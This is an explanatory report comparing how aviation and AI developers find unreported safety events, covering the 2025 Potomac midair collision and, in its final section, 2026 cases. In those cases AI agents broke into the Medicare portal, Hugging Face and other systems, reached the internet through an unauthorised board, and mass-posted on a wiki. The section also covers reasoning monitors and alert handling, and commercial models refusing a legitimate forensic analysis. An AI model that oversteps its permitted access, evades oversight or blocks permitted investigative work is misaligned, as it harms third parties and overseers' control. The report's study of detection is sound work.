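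Some pilots told Hutter and Lloyd-Bostock that they report an event when they know the software will flag it, partly to avoid questions later. This enlarges the overlap and makes the estimate too low again. If crews instead stayed silent because they assumed the airline already had the data, the overlap would shrink and the estimate would be too high. False alarms in the recordings and failures to match reports with the right flights would also make it too high. If analysts missed 10 of the 40 matches, the estimate would rise from 300 to 400.

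The method cannot count events that neither channel could detect, such as a misunderstanding that no sensor measures and no crew member notices. It also needs the total number of reports, including those about events that the recorders missed. Nichanian and colleagues give figures only for reports that match a flagged event, which is not enough to estimate how many events happened at that airline.

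### Watching ordinary flights

A Line Operations Safety Audit sends trained observers to sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record the difficulties the crew faces, the mistakes it makes and how it deals with them. The crew has to understand that it is not being graded, or it will behave as if it were taking a test. The audit can catch mistakes that the crew doesn't notice and that sensors don't measure. An observer could hear a controller assign one altitude, see a pilot enter another, and record the error even if the crew corrected it before the aircraft changed altitude.

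An observer also sees errors that crews handle well. Accident investigations rarely reveal these errors, because they begin with flights on which the crew did not recover. If most crews make the same slip at the same point in a checklist and then catch it, the airline can change the checklist before a crew misses it.

The main weakness is that an airline can afford to observe only a small number of flights. If observers ride on 300 flights and a certain error happens on one flight in 50, they should see it about six times, though the count could easily be three or nine by chance. If the error happens on one flight in 10,000, they have about a 3% chance of seeing it at all. An airline can learn a lot about everyday habits from an audit of this size, but almost nothing about the premature descents that Honeywell found.

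Crews may also fly more carefully with an observer in the cockpit, which would make the measured error rate too low. An airline with flight data monitoring could test for this by comparing recordings from observed flights with recordings from similar unobserved flights. The test would cover speed and descent rate, but not what the pilots said to each other.

### Asking pilots chosen by chance

NASA tried a different approach with a telephone survey called the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS). NASA's confidential system receives reports only from people who choose to send them, but for NAOMS, NASA's team selected pilots at random. The team asked them how much they had flown and how many times various events had happened to them in a recent period, such as the last 60 days. The questions covered every such event the pilots remembered, reported or not.

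The survey selected pilots at random and then counted every flight each of them had made. The National Academies volume on the survey calls this a cluster sample. Flights by the same pilot resemble one another, so 50 flights by one pilot provide less information than 50 flights by different pilots.

The survey can also count an event more than once, because an airliner has at least two pilots. Suppose it reaches one pilot in 50 and those pilots remember 20 near-collisions. Multiplying by 50 gives 1,000, but two pilots were present at each event and either could have been sampled, so the real number is about 500. The rate per flight is less distorted because the survey also counts each flight twice, but long flights with three or four pilots still get too much weight.

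The dispute over NAOMS is mainly about whether the answers were good enough to use. The survey's defenders argue that answers from nearly 20,000 airline pilots showed that it could reliably detect changes in event rates over time. The National Research Council's committee was much more critical. One complaint was that the airline survey mixed markedly different kinds of flying, because it included events and hours from pilots' other operations when it should have covered only their airline flights. A pilot who flies an airliner during the week and a small private aircraft at weekends could add a private-flying event to the airline rate.

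The committee also examined the raw answers, which NASA had released uncleaned. According to the National Academies volume, a significant proportion of the nonzero answers were implausible, for both the number of events and the number of flights or hours.

Errors in the number of events can distort a survey's estimated event rate much more than errors in the number of flights. Suppose 1,000 pilots make 50 flights each and 20 of them remember one event each, for a rate of 20 events in 50,000 flights. If an interviewer types 500 flights instead of 50 for one pilot, the rate falls by less than 1%. If the interviewer types 10 events instead of one, the total rises from 20 to 29 and the rate rises by 45%. A few bad answers distort the rates of rare events most, and those are the events a safety survey most needs to measure.

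Both sides could be partly right, because a trend is easier to measure than the true number of events. If pilots always overstate how often an event happens by half, the survey gives the wrong number every year but still shows whether the number is rising. That works only while the errors stay the same. A change in the mix of flying, the wording of a question or the way interviewers enter answers could look like a change in safety. The committee's findings are good reason to distrust NAOMS as a count of events. They are a weaker objection to surveying a random sample of pilots, since tighter questions and an immediate check on impossible answers would have removed some of the faults.

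## Why did combined data not prevent the 2025 Washington collision?

Every way of finding safety events misses some, so airlines and regulators try to combine sources. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. In the years before, radar had recorded thousands of close encounters between helicopters and airliners around the airport, and pilots and controllers had reported some of them. The FAA had access to these records but did not recognise the danger, and it turned down proposals from controllers who had recognised it.

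### How an airline joins reports to flight data

Flight data can show what an aircraft did, and a crew's report can explain why. The European Operators Flight Data Monitoring forum (EOFDM), a voluntary industry group, collected advice on combining the two in *Breaking the Silos* (2024). EASA promotes the document as good practice, but it is not official EASA guidance.

The airline first has to confirm that a report and a recording are from the same flight, which it can do by matching the flight number or aircraft registration and the departure date and time. It can then add the weather, runway condition, nearby traffic and the crew's recent working hours. The details used for matching can also identify the crew, so the airline has to apply its confidentiality rules to the combined file too.

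The extra information can change which event looks dangerous. In one EOFDM example, software rates a landing amber if the aircraft touches down at least 900 metres past the start of the runway, and red from 1,050 metres. A red landing at Dubai was harmless because the runway was dry and the aircraft had a headwind and more than 3,200 metres of runway left. An amber landing at New Delhi was much riskier because the aircraft was close to its maximum landing weight and had an 11-knot tailwind. With the automatic brakes on low, it should have stopped with only 215 metres to spare, but the late touchdown used up that margin and the crew had to brake manually.

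Analysts can also use a crew's report to decide what to search for. One crew reported that their aircraft had swung sharply to the right while slowing down after landing and had nearly left the side of the runway. The airline's flight data team examined two months of landings and found that a significant number of pilots were steering the nose wheel by hand at well over 60 knots, against the manufacturer's advice. The steering system limits how far the nose wheel can turn, and the limit rises as the aircraft slows. Under hard braking, it can rise so quickly that a hand movement that had little effect suddenly turns the wheel sharply. The safety department had not known about the habit. It informed the manufacturer, warned its pilots and changed their training.

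Flight data can also show that a problem persists after crews stop reporting it, which EOFDM says they tend to do after a few occurrences.

In autumn 2023, EOFDM surveyed 46 aircraft operators, and 98% said they used flight data together with occurrence reports to manage risk. This figure does not show how often they match the two. Five years earlier, operators had named time and resources as the main obstacles to combining them. EOFDM says that without software to link them automatically, matching is slow manual work and impractical to do systematically.

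Only 17% of the operators combined flight data with traffic data or with their fatigue management systems. Traffic data matters for mid-air collisions because an aircraft's recorder holds little information about other aircraft. EOFDM gives a near miss between two aircraft as a case where flight data alone cannot establish what happened.

### A national pool of safety data

The FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) combines safety data on a national scale. According to the NTSB's final report on the accident, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), ASIAS receives flight data from the FOQA programmes of multiple airlines and the reports that pilots file through ASAP. It also receives controllers' mandatory reports and the voluntary reports they file through a programme similar to ASAP.

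Airlines that take part in ASIAS can request flight data combined across operators. PSA Airlines, which operated the airliner in the collision, took part, but the Army did not. Even the NTSB needed an agreement with the programme's Executive Board to obtain combined data on the distances between aircraft. It received only general summaries of the voluntary reports, because ASIAS manages them as protected proprietary data.

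These limits help keep airlines and crews willing to contribute, but an organisation outside the pool cannot ask how often its own aircraft appear in it.

The FAA also has two systems that measure the distance between aircraft. Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment (ARIA) searches radar data for aircraft less than 8.33 nautical miles apart horizontally. It calculates a risk index from their current distance, projected closest distance and closing speed, and sends the riskiest encounters to FAA reviewers. ASIAS analysts can also use ARIA data.

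The Performance Data Analysis and Reporting System (PDARS) joins radar data into complete flight paths. The FAA mainly uses it to study how efficiently traffic moves, but can also use it to count the aircraft that came within a chosen distance of each other.

### The collision over the Potomac

The airliner, American Airlines flight 5342 from Wichita, was approaching runway 1 from the south with 64 people on board. The controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead, which meant turning right and then left across the Potomac. An Army Black Hawk helicopter carrying three crew was flying south along Route 4, a charted helicopter route that follows the river's east bank past the airport. The published maximum altitude there was 200 feet. The two aircraft collided at 8:48 pm at about 278 feet.

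The helicopter route was dangerous even for a crew that obeyed its 200-foot altitude limit. A helicopter at that height over the shoreline would have passed about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal path to runway 33, and the gap would have been smaller further out over the water. Controllers kept helicopters and airliners apart mainly by visual separation, in which a crew that reports seeing the other aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it.

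The helicopter's instructor pilot twice told the controller that he had the airliner in sight. NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy, in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that the pilot had probably fallen into the habit of answering before he had found the traffic. Another Army instructor admitted doing this when the traffic was far away. Seventeen seconds before the impact, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the airliner, but the crew did not hear this because somebody in the helicopter had pressed a microphone switch. The airliner's collision-avoidance system announced nearby traffic but could not issue a resolution advisory, because it suppresses them below 900 feet during descent to avoid nuisance alarms.

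In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB blamed the FAA's placement of the helicopter route, its failure to review routes and data, and its failure to act on recommendations (*Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*). It also blamed overreliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear, the controllers' workload, and the Army's failure to teach pilots about altimeter errors. It listed poor data sharing and analysis as a contributing factor. Better analysis could have exposed the danger of the route, but it would not have fixed the radio problem or reduced the controllers' workload that night.

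### Where the count of 15,214 came from

Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times near the airport. In 85 of these encounters, all involving arriving airliners, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The 15,214 encounters were equal to 1.6% of the airport's 944,179 airline arrivals and departures in that period. The 85 closer encounters were equal to about 0.009%, not the 0.004% given in the final report.

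Public accounts differ on the source of these numbers. FlightGlobal reported that Homendy told reporters on 11 March 2025 that they came "from a voluntary safety reporting system that FAA could have used any time". The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, released that day, gives the two counts just after a paragraph about voluntary reports, which may explain the confusion.

According to the final report, ASIAS analysts counted the encounters from radar data. NTSB investigator Jana Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, attributed the monthly average of 390 to ARIA. The counts therefore do not depend on anyone choosing to report. The number 85 is also easy to misread, because pilots filed 85 ASAP reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport, which are separate records from a different period.

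Price also disclosed that the first ASIAS estimates conflicted with later ones, which led the NTSB to set up a group to examine the data. The table shows some of what the group found in each source.

| Source | Who had access | What it recorded near the airport | Total | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' ASAP reports | The pilot's airline, ASIAS | Close calls with helicopters, February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 | 1.5 |
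| Controllers' voluntary reports | FAA, ASIAS | The same, January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 | 0.2 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | FAA, ASIAS | The same, March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 | 0.7 |
| NASA's confidential reports | Public | The same, 1988 to 2024 | 33 | Under 0.1 |
| Army near-miss reports | Army | Any near miss, October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Airliners' flight data | Each airline, ASIAS | Resolution advisories caused by helicopters, 2021 to 2024 | 78 | 1.6 |
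| ARIA | FAA, ASIAS | Within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet, October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 | 390 |
| ARIA | FAA, ASIAS | Within 1,500 feet and 200 feet, same period | 85 | 2.2 |
| PDARS | FAA | Within 500 feet of a helicopter on Route 1 or 4, January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 | 5.6 |

The PDARS average is the NTSB's own. It implies about 62 months of data, although the dates span 86.

A radar count does not show whether the crews could see each other. Visual separation was routine, so many of the 15,214 encounters were probably legal and uneventful. A helicopter a nautical mile (about 6,076 feet) to one side poses no immediate risk of collision. The large number shows how heavily the airport relied on pilots to keep their aircraft apart. The 85 closest encounters are better evidence of danger, though the final report does not describe them as serious.

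Pilots' and controllers' reports were much rarer, and finding them among the others would have required someone to search specifically for helicopters. The 85 ASAP reports made up about 0.5% of the 16,116 that mentioned the airport, and the 90 mandatory reports made up about 0.05% of 172,518.

Anyone who read the reports to NASA would have learned things that radar could not show. The reports described garbled helicopter transmissions, controllers struggling to handle helicopters and airliners at once, and helicopters well above their permitted altitude. One pilot landing on runway 33 described a helicopter crew that confirmed it had the airliner in sight and then appeared to turn into its path.

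### Thousands of encounters, reviewed one at a time

An organisation can record events and still fail to recognise a pattern in them or act on it. At Washington, the FAA's radar systems recorded the encounters, but the officials responsible for safety analysis did not recognise the pattern. Controllers in the tower recognised the danger years before the collision but had no power to move the route.

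ARIA flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, about 24 a month. FAA reviewers did not classify any of them as a near mid-air collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period. Homendy told Congress that the reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. An encounter broke no rule if the helicopter crew had accepted visual separation, however close the aircraft came. Reviewers could correctly find no violation hundreds of times without asking why so many airliners were encountering helicopters in the same place.

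The reviewers also did not normally look for voluntary reports. One FAA safety manager acknowledged that reviewers could differ on how likely a collision had been. The FAA's risk policy ranks measurements above personal judgement, because judgement has the largest margin of error. Yet the reviewers replaced ARIA's measurements with their own judgement, without the pilots' accounts that might have improved it.

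Nobody routinely added up the close encounters. When the FAA plotted its PDARS data on a map after the accident, close encounters clustered in several places, including the accident site. The FAA had never used PDARS to track them, and it had no standard definition of "too close" for comparing airports or years. Price said the FAA had missed the pattern, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*.

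In the FAA's defence, Reagan National looked safer than average on one common measure, so an official who compared airports this way would have had no reason to single it out. From February 2020 to February 2025, airliners near the airport received 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, and the airport ranked 114th of 257.

But the measure did not cover the most dangerous place, because an airliner about to cross Route 4 on its way to runway 33 was already too low to receive a resolution advisory. Runway 33 also took only about 4% of arrivals, so its risk would have been hard to see in an airport-wide average. Hard landings on one runway at Bristol went unnoticed in a similar way. The FAA needed to look at where encounters happened, and it had the data to do so.

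The operators knew even less. PSA could see its own pilots' reports and ASIAS data on resolution advisories, but not the distances in ARIA or PDARS. It often did not review an advisory until several months after the event. Helicopter operators mostly did not know that their aircraft had set off advisories in airliners, because a helicopter without the same equipment gets no alarm.

Identifying the other aircraft after an advisory is difficult. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory studied 366 advisories issued near the airport between April 2023 and March 2025, and could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123 cases. In 56 of those cases it was a helicopter, nearly always police or medical. One helicopter operator changed its procedures once it learned that its aircraft were involved. This single case suggests that prompt notice can lead an operator to act without being ordered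 to.

At the NTSB's hearing in the summer of 2025, FAA officials acknowledged that the agency's air traffic organisation had missed the indicators of risk. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, whose department includes the FAA, had said in March that "the data was there" and that the failure to analyse it properly made him angry.

### Warnings from the control tower

In 2013, a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the area where the 2025 accident happened. Controllers at the airport formed a helicopter working group, which proposed moving or removing the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport and repeated the proposal in later years. The group's members recalled hearing little from senior managers about why the FAA had not adopted it.

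The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart where conflicts were likely. The FAA refused, saying that the term applied to ground movements and was not in the specification for such charts. This may have been a fair reading of the specification, but the refusal did nothing to reduce the risk. The FAA could have used another word or warned pilots another way.

The FAA missed another chance to look at the route. Its own rules require an annual review of every helicopter route chart, but it could not produce any record of these reviews for the Washington area, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had done them. A retired FAA specialist who inspected the tower's work as a contractor for nine months had also told the tower's manager that he was worried about conflicts with the helicopter routes.

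Evidence about how freely people could speak is mixed. Controllers at the airport told investigators they felt comfortable filing voluntary reports, and they filed 520 between 2011 and 2023. But some FAA staff feared retaliation, and one safety specialist would not talk to investigators until she had retired. Price told the Board that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad", according to the Washington Examiner. People may have felt safer filing a confidential form than challenging a manager in person.

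The controllers' experience also shows the limits of more reporting. They had described the hazard, named the place and proposed a remedy. Unlike in 1974, the FAA had both the warning and the measurements, but nobody presented them together to an official who could close the route.

### Army helicopters without flight data monitoring

The Army had no flight data monitoring programme for its helicopters, although Defense Department policy required one. An FAA analysis of 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4, which includes the collision site, found that 260 (49%) exceeded the altitude limit at least once. The analysis covered all helicopter operators, but military flights made up 79% of helicopter traffic on the area's routes, so the Army would probably have found many of its own flights above the limit if it had monitored them.

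Crews could exceed the 200-foot limit without knowing it, in which case they would not report it. A barometric altimeter, which works out height from air pressure, can be wrong by enough to matter with a limit that low. About four minutes before the collision, one of the helicopter's pilots gave their altitude as 300 feet and the other as 400, and neither mentioned the difference.

The NTSB thought that Army analysts would probably have found the high flights if they had been studying data from the helicopters. But the recorder on the accident helicopter did not store the date, time or position, and its pressure altitude readings were invalid. Since the altitude limit changes along the route, an analyst would have had to combine the recordings with radar tracks or other position data.

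Pilots in the Army brigade also filed no operational hazard reports on any subject in the year before the accident. Soldiers said they felt able to raise concerns with their commanders, so investigators found no sign that fear explained the lack of reports. Until shortly before the accident, one full-time safety manager covered five battalions and could give only half his time to flight safety. Freedom from punishment was evidently not enough to produce reports when almost nobody had time to ask for them or study them.

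At the hearing, the Army blamed funding and staffing problems. An official at its Combat Readiness Center said the Office of the Secretary of Defense had turned down the Army's requests to fund flight data monitoring. The Army's director of safety acknowledged the staffing problems and said the Army was revising how it decides the number of people each unit needs. The lack of funding explains why the Army had no recordings to study, but not why it did not ask the FAA for its data or why it made little use of the data the FAA published.

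### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB made 50 recommendations in January 2026, 33 of them to the FAA and eight to the Army. The table groups the main recommendations on safety data by the step they are meant to improve.

| Step | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Recording events | The Army should monitor flight data from its helicopters in US airspace, check at least every 18 months that recorded data are accurate, and ask its pilots why they don't file reports. |
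| Recognising patterns | The FAA should define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of where such encounters happen. It should also notify the operators involved while the data are still available. |
| Acting on patterns | The FAA should carry out the annual reviews of helicopter routes that its rules already require. An independent panel should examine the safety culture of its air traffic organisation, and auditors should check whether that organisation works with outside operators. |

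The public database would be the largest change. Airlines, helicopter operators and journalists could spot a cluster of safety events themselves, and the FAA would find it harder to leave a proposal like the working group's unanswered. Publishing radar data is also less likely to damage trust than publishing pilots' reports, because radar data don't depend on anyone volunteering them. Military and police operators may still object to publishing the movements of sensitive flights.

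Its value would depend on the distance limit. A limit of one nautical mile and 400 feet would fill the database with routine passes, and people could easily misread the count without context, as they have with the 15,214 figure. A limit of 500 feet would measure danger more clearly but capture fewer events, making trends harder to spot. The FAA could publish counts for several distances, as the NTSB did in its report.

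The recommendations are weaker on the last step, because none of them requires the FAA to answer a control tower's safety proposal by a deadline or to give reasons for rejecting it. The NTSB also cannot force the FAA to follow its advice. After a 2019 collision between two sightseeing aircraft in Alaska, the NTSB recommended equipment that would show some pilots the positions of other aircraft broadcasting their location. In November 2024, two months before the Washington collision, the FAA replied that its existing requirements were adequate. At the 2025 hearing, an FAA official said the agency now supported a wider requirement.

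### What has changed since the collision

The FAA restricted helicopter traffic within two days of the accident. On 14 March 2025, three days after the NTSB asked for limits on Route 4, the FAA removed the stretch beside the airport from its charts. The controllers' group had sought this for years, and the FAA did it about six weeks after the fatal accident. Police and medical helicopters still need a way past the airport, and the FAA said it would design an alternative route.

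The FAA has also begun to use the data it previously neglected. It studied helicopter routes at US airports other than Reagan National by combining PDARS flight paths, resolution advisories and reports of near collisions, which shows that the necessary method was available to it. In January 2026 the FAA told the NTSB that it had since analysed helicopter traffic at Reagan National and changed the chart again, but the NTSB had not received the analysis when it finished its report. In December 2025 the FAA announced that a single safety management system would replace the separate ones run by its branches.

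Congress has also taken up the recommendations. In March 2026, the leaders of two House committees were revising a bill, the ALERT Act, with technical advice from the NTSB, according to *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026).

The Army changed its reporting system in 2025 so that every report goes to the unit's safety officer, who must respond to it. This could help with one common reason for not reporting, the belief that nobody will do anything. A 2024 directive called for the Army to write its wider safety management system into its regulations by September 2026 and to comply with it fully by the end of 2030.

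## How are unnoticed events in deployed AI systems found today?

AI developers log much of what their systems do, as airlines keep flight data. In 2026 several developers searched their old logs and found that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers weeks or months earlier. Most of these break-ins happened during training or testing, before any customer used the systems, but they affected real computers.

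### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites and running programs, with little supervision. OpenAI had asked this one to research medical spending, and it retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

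The Australian government did not detect an OpenAI agent's break-in to its health portal, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would look at why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's security team found the break-in later, while reviewing billions of past runs after another incident, and had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare, using an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email.

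OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the event and another 29 to report it. (The commonly quoted total of 84 days counts from the American date of the event to the Australian date of the report. Using Australian dates for both gives 83.) According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records.

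### What the law requires

The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws that require AI developers to report incidents.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (such as those used in hiring or credit scoring) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened |
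| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents of the same kinds; a code of practice adds serious security breaches | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Theft of a model or loss of control over it that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services; in the urgent case, an authority such as the police |
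| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred | The state, which has a new oversight office in its Department of Financial Services |

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act applies from January 2027. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The reporting duty for high-risk systems will probably have little effect before those dates.

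These rules mostly apply only after serious harm, while the EU's aviation list includes events that hurt nobody, such as a rejected take-off. The Medicare break-in injured no one, so it would not clearly count under California's law. It might count as a security breach under the EU code, depending on how a regulator reads that category. Every deadline starts when the company learns of the event or decides that it qualifies, so none would have shortened the 54 days in which OpenAI did not know about the break-in.

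Some events don't fit cleanly into existing reporting categories. In one case, OpenAI's agents made about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The EU code, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but the posts don't fit cleanly into either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

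General laws can fill part of the gap. EU data protection law requires an organisation to tell its regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a report that the Spanish regulator was investigating in September 2026. An AI agent had allegedly logged in, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. The duty to report falls on the organisation that held the data, and it would not have covered the Medicare case if, as OpenAI says, its agent reached no personal data.

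### Press reports, outside researchers and staff

No voluntary reporting channel for AI receives first-hand accounts on the scale that NASA's does for aviation. The best-known public collection of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database, is run by a non-profit and consists largely of news stories and other published accounts. Anyone can submit one, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident. An event that no journalist has covered will rarely appear there.

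The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor in which AI software writes the summaries and explains why each story counts. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September. It covers break-ins that took place between April and July, which Anthropic, the company responsible, had disclosed on 30 July.

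The monitor also counts events outside AI systems. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) covers a company reorganisation, which is included because it could plausibly make future incidents more likely. Such entries may be useful for following the news, but, as with aviation reports, a rise in the monitor's total need not mean more failures.

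Outside researchers have found events that the developer had not disclosed. The German wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt its deleted pages from the edit history and published their findings on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks.

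In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI explained that it had treated misalignment (AI behaviour its developer did not intend) "largely as a research question" to discuss in publications, while it had handled security breaches as incidents with an established procedure. The wiki posts were misalignment without a security breach, so the company had no rule about when to disclose them. On 16 September it published a framework for reporting such cases, along with six it had not disclosed before.

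Other researchers, based at the research lab Transluce, searched public records of web traffic from a web security service and a Portuguese web archive. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) report two failed hacking attempts, one on a US Department of Education site and one on Canada's national archives. They found no case in which agents reached non-public information. The earliest agent activity they have found dates from 6 March, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*.

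The forensics company Asymmetric Security began its own search in late September. Within days it had traced OpenAI agents' activity between March and 20 September to 55 websites (Smalley, 2026, *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*).

These searches worked because the agents left traces that the public could see. The same method would find nothing in a company's private network, or in a conversation where a chatbot gave one person dangerous advice. Transluce also could not clearly tie some of the activity to OpenAI, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. The Education Department checked its own systems and found no evidence of impact, which fits Transluce's finding that the attempt had failed.

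Staff are the third voluntary source. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report them, and requires the largest developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally. It also requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public. But a report can reach a company without reaching anyone who understands it. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The people who handled a related outage on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Six days later, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

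### Automated review by developers

Developers can also search their records without waiting for anyone to complain. For example, Anthropic's tool Clio, which its researchers described in 2024, uses a model to summarise each conversation without identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. To protect users' privacy, analysts see only the groups, and the tool discards any group that comes from too few people.

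Clio resembles the routine measurements that airlines take from every flight. It discards small groups of conversations to protect individuals, but this may hide an unusual failure that affects only three people.

Other systems look at individual records. According to Gizmodo, software flags ChatGPT conversations in which a user may be planning to hurt someone, and a human reviewer can contact the police if the threat seems imminent. Because this software looks for dangerous users, it would not flag a confident wrong answer about a medicine.

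For agents, reviewers can examine actions as well as words. The table shows how much of their activity developers have said they examined.

| What the developer reviewed | Coverage | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal coding agents | A "significant majority" of use, amounting to tens of millions of runs | Found every case that staff had reported, and others |
| OpenAI's training runs for its most advanced models, before August 2026 | "Many" | Unauthorised behaviour became more frequent during one run |
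| OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of July 2026 | None while they ran | Nothing flagged at the time |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, searched afterwards | 141,006 runs that could have reached the internet | Six runs, in three incidents |
| ChatGPT conversations about harming others | No figure | No figure |

The coding-agent result comes from AiNews, which adds that the monitor flags misbehaviour within 30 minutes. This result is the closest AI equivalent to the Cranfield comparison of pilots' reports with flight data. The monitor found everything that staff had reported and more, so staff were evidently missing or not reporting some events. The result does not show how many events both staff and the monitor missed. The monitor is also an AI model made by the same company as the coding agent, so the two models could share blind spots.

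Anthropic's six runs are about one in 23,500. At that rate, even a good monitor would produce mostly false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one run in 1,000, reviewers would have to check about 141 harmless runs to find the six that mattered. OpenAI's post on the Hugging Face incident does not include a false-alarm rate for OpenAI's monitors.

OpenAI says that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The claim is plausible, but the July incident is a favorable test because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what the investigation found. A fairer test would use incidents the monitor's designers had not seen. OpenAI now requires this monitoring, which reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works, whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or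 testing.

Someone also has to act on an alert. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged the agents' activity on 27 June, but the run continued until a system failed on 4 July, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Who noticed first in 2026

The table sets out the main cases of 2026 for which somebody has published dates. "Testing" includes training.

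| What happened | When | Where it arose | Who noticed first, and how | Time until noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents looked for data on many public and government websites, sometimes breaking the sites' rules | March to September | Testing, in the cases OpenAI has confirmed | Mostly outside researchers, in public web records | Up to about six months |
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | Earliest in April | Testing | Anthropic, by searching old logs on 23 and 24 July | About three months for the earliest |
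| A Google model entered the systems of three companies | May | Testing | Irregular, the firm running the test, which told Google at the end of July | Two to three months |
| An OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal | 19 June (18 June in the US) | Testing | OpenAI, by searching old logs, by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Testing | Hugging Face, through automated detection, by 16 July | Five days at most |
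| An agent tried to steal cloud credentials from Perplexity, an AI search company, and related attacks succeeded at two others | Reported in December | An attack in the real world | Perplexity, which blocked the attempt | Not published |
| Agents stole data from an unnamed company and encrypted its files within 14 minutes | 2026 | An attack in the real world | The victim, through an outage | About four and a half hours |

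Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* says the last case rests on one security expert's television interview, which nobody has independently verified. The Perplexity case comes from The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). In both cases, somebody apparently directed the agents to attack, so the victim may have no way to learn whose model was involved.

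On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in without knowing which AI model was responsible (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company had detected it with software that uses AI to pick out meaningful signals among security alerts. When it then tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

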